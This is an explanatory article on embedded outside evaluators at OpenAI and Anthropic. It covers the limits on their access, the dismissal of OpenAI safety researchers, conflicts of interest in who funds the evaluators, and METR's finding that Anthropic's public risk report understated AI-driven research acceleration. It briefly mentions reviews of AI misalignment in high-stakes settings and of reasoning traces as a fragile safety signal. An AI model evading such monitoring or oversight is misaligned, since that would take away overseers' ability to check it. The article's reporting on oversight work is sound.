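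The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken or pass on rumours, and a company shouldn't have to answer in public for every casual remark. But a requirement to look for a second source would serve that purpose without giving OpenAI a say. The rule also exposes the engineer, because managers who are asked to confirm a particular fact may work out who disclosed it. The list of approved staff exposes employees too, because one who isn't on it and approaches Apollo with a concern can't discuss it properly until Apollo has told OpenAI. METR had better terms at Anthropic in 2025, when it could contact volunteers and other employees in private.

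OpenAI's staff had reason to be careful because the company had recently dismissed three safety researchers, all closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi's summary of the company's side, it fired them for some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had led the 2025 paper that called reasoning traces a fragile opportunity for safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two organisations investigating the attack.

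The researchers have spoken mostly about what happened to Altman's promise. Balesni wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already publicly committed to employee-like access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly.

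The two accounts are compatible, since the researchers could have broken a rule about confidential information and still be right about the programme. Either way, other employees have seen colleagues lose their jobs over what they shared with outsiders, and will probably volunteer less to outsiders in future.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked. She also objected that the assessors had no access to Slack, where they could see what staff say to one another when they aren't preparing answers for an assessor.

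OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and have a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

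Her description may well be accurate, but Altman promised something broader. The lack of standards is also a weaker excuse than it would have been in September, since Anthropic had published its terms a month earlier. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is a serious omission, because other outsiders can test a released model, but only someone inside the company can find out whether it ignored its own rules. He still welcomes the programme as a first step with good partners.

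### Who pays and who chooses

METR is funded by donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its funding update. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute among its donors. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts access and free tokens from them. Anthropic could stop METR from doing this kind of work at the company by ending the arrangement, though that would not bankrupt METR. METR's account of how it wrote the four-company report shows that such considerations affect its work.

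Accenture's position is harder to defend. Anthropic named the consulting firm as its first embedded evaluator and pays directly for the work, which is led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. The two companies already had a joint business group, announced in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

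Accenture would fail that test, and its role is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own requirements. Clubic lists four: expertise, access, freedom to publish, and independence. Anthropic takes independence to rule out holding a stake in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but the partners who run the joint group would not welcome a damning report from their colleagues. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for funding, access and reporting, and says it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would fund their own work. For now, it gives its other evaluators more limited access than it gives METR.

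Some critics see the same problem here as in accounting, where companies pick and pay the firms that check their books. These critics want governments to do the evaluations instead. Anthropic prefers to compare its programme with banking, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. It concedes the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and takes part voluntarily.

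In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. Large banks, by comparison, get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established practice. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the announcement the best news he had seen all week. Krell's criticism is fair as a limit on what METR can cover, and the Hugging Face investigation supports it. But the size of the team matters less than whether Anthropic lets it choose what to examine, because six people with that freedom may find more than a much larger team without it.

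### METR's finding on the speed of Anthropic's research

As part of a project that predated Anthropic's embedded programme, METR published two reviews of the company's August risk report. The first, on 20 October, covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, and the second, on 5 November, covered automated AI research. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the November review drew on interviews with employees and about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October.

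METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed AI itself was much of the reason. After comparing the public risk report with the private version and other internal data, METR concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. A longer version of the story, by Chan and Huamani, adds that METR's team had some disagreements and uncertainty about the result. It also quotes METR's simplest evidence, that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years to October 2025.

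No outsider could have reached this conclusion about the public report without seeing the private one. The conclusion was also unwelcome to Anthropic, because Amodei had called for a slowdown during the period METR was studying and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic still let METR publish it, which is better evidence of METR's independence than the wording of any agreement.

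The redactions limited METR's findings more in November than in 2025, when they had removed little that affected its conclusions. This time they kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration, which was the subject of the review. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions and admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He said that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Helping others go faster is a real safety concern, but it applies much more to disclosing the methods behind the speedup than to disclosing its size. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.
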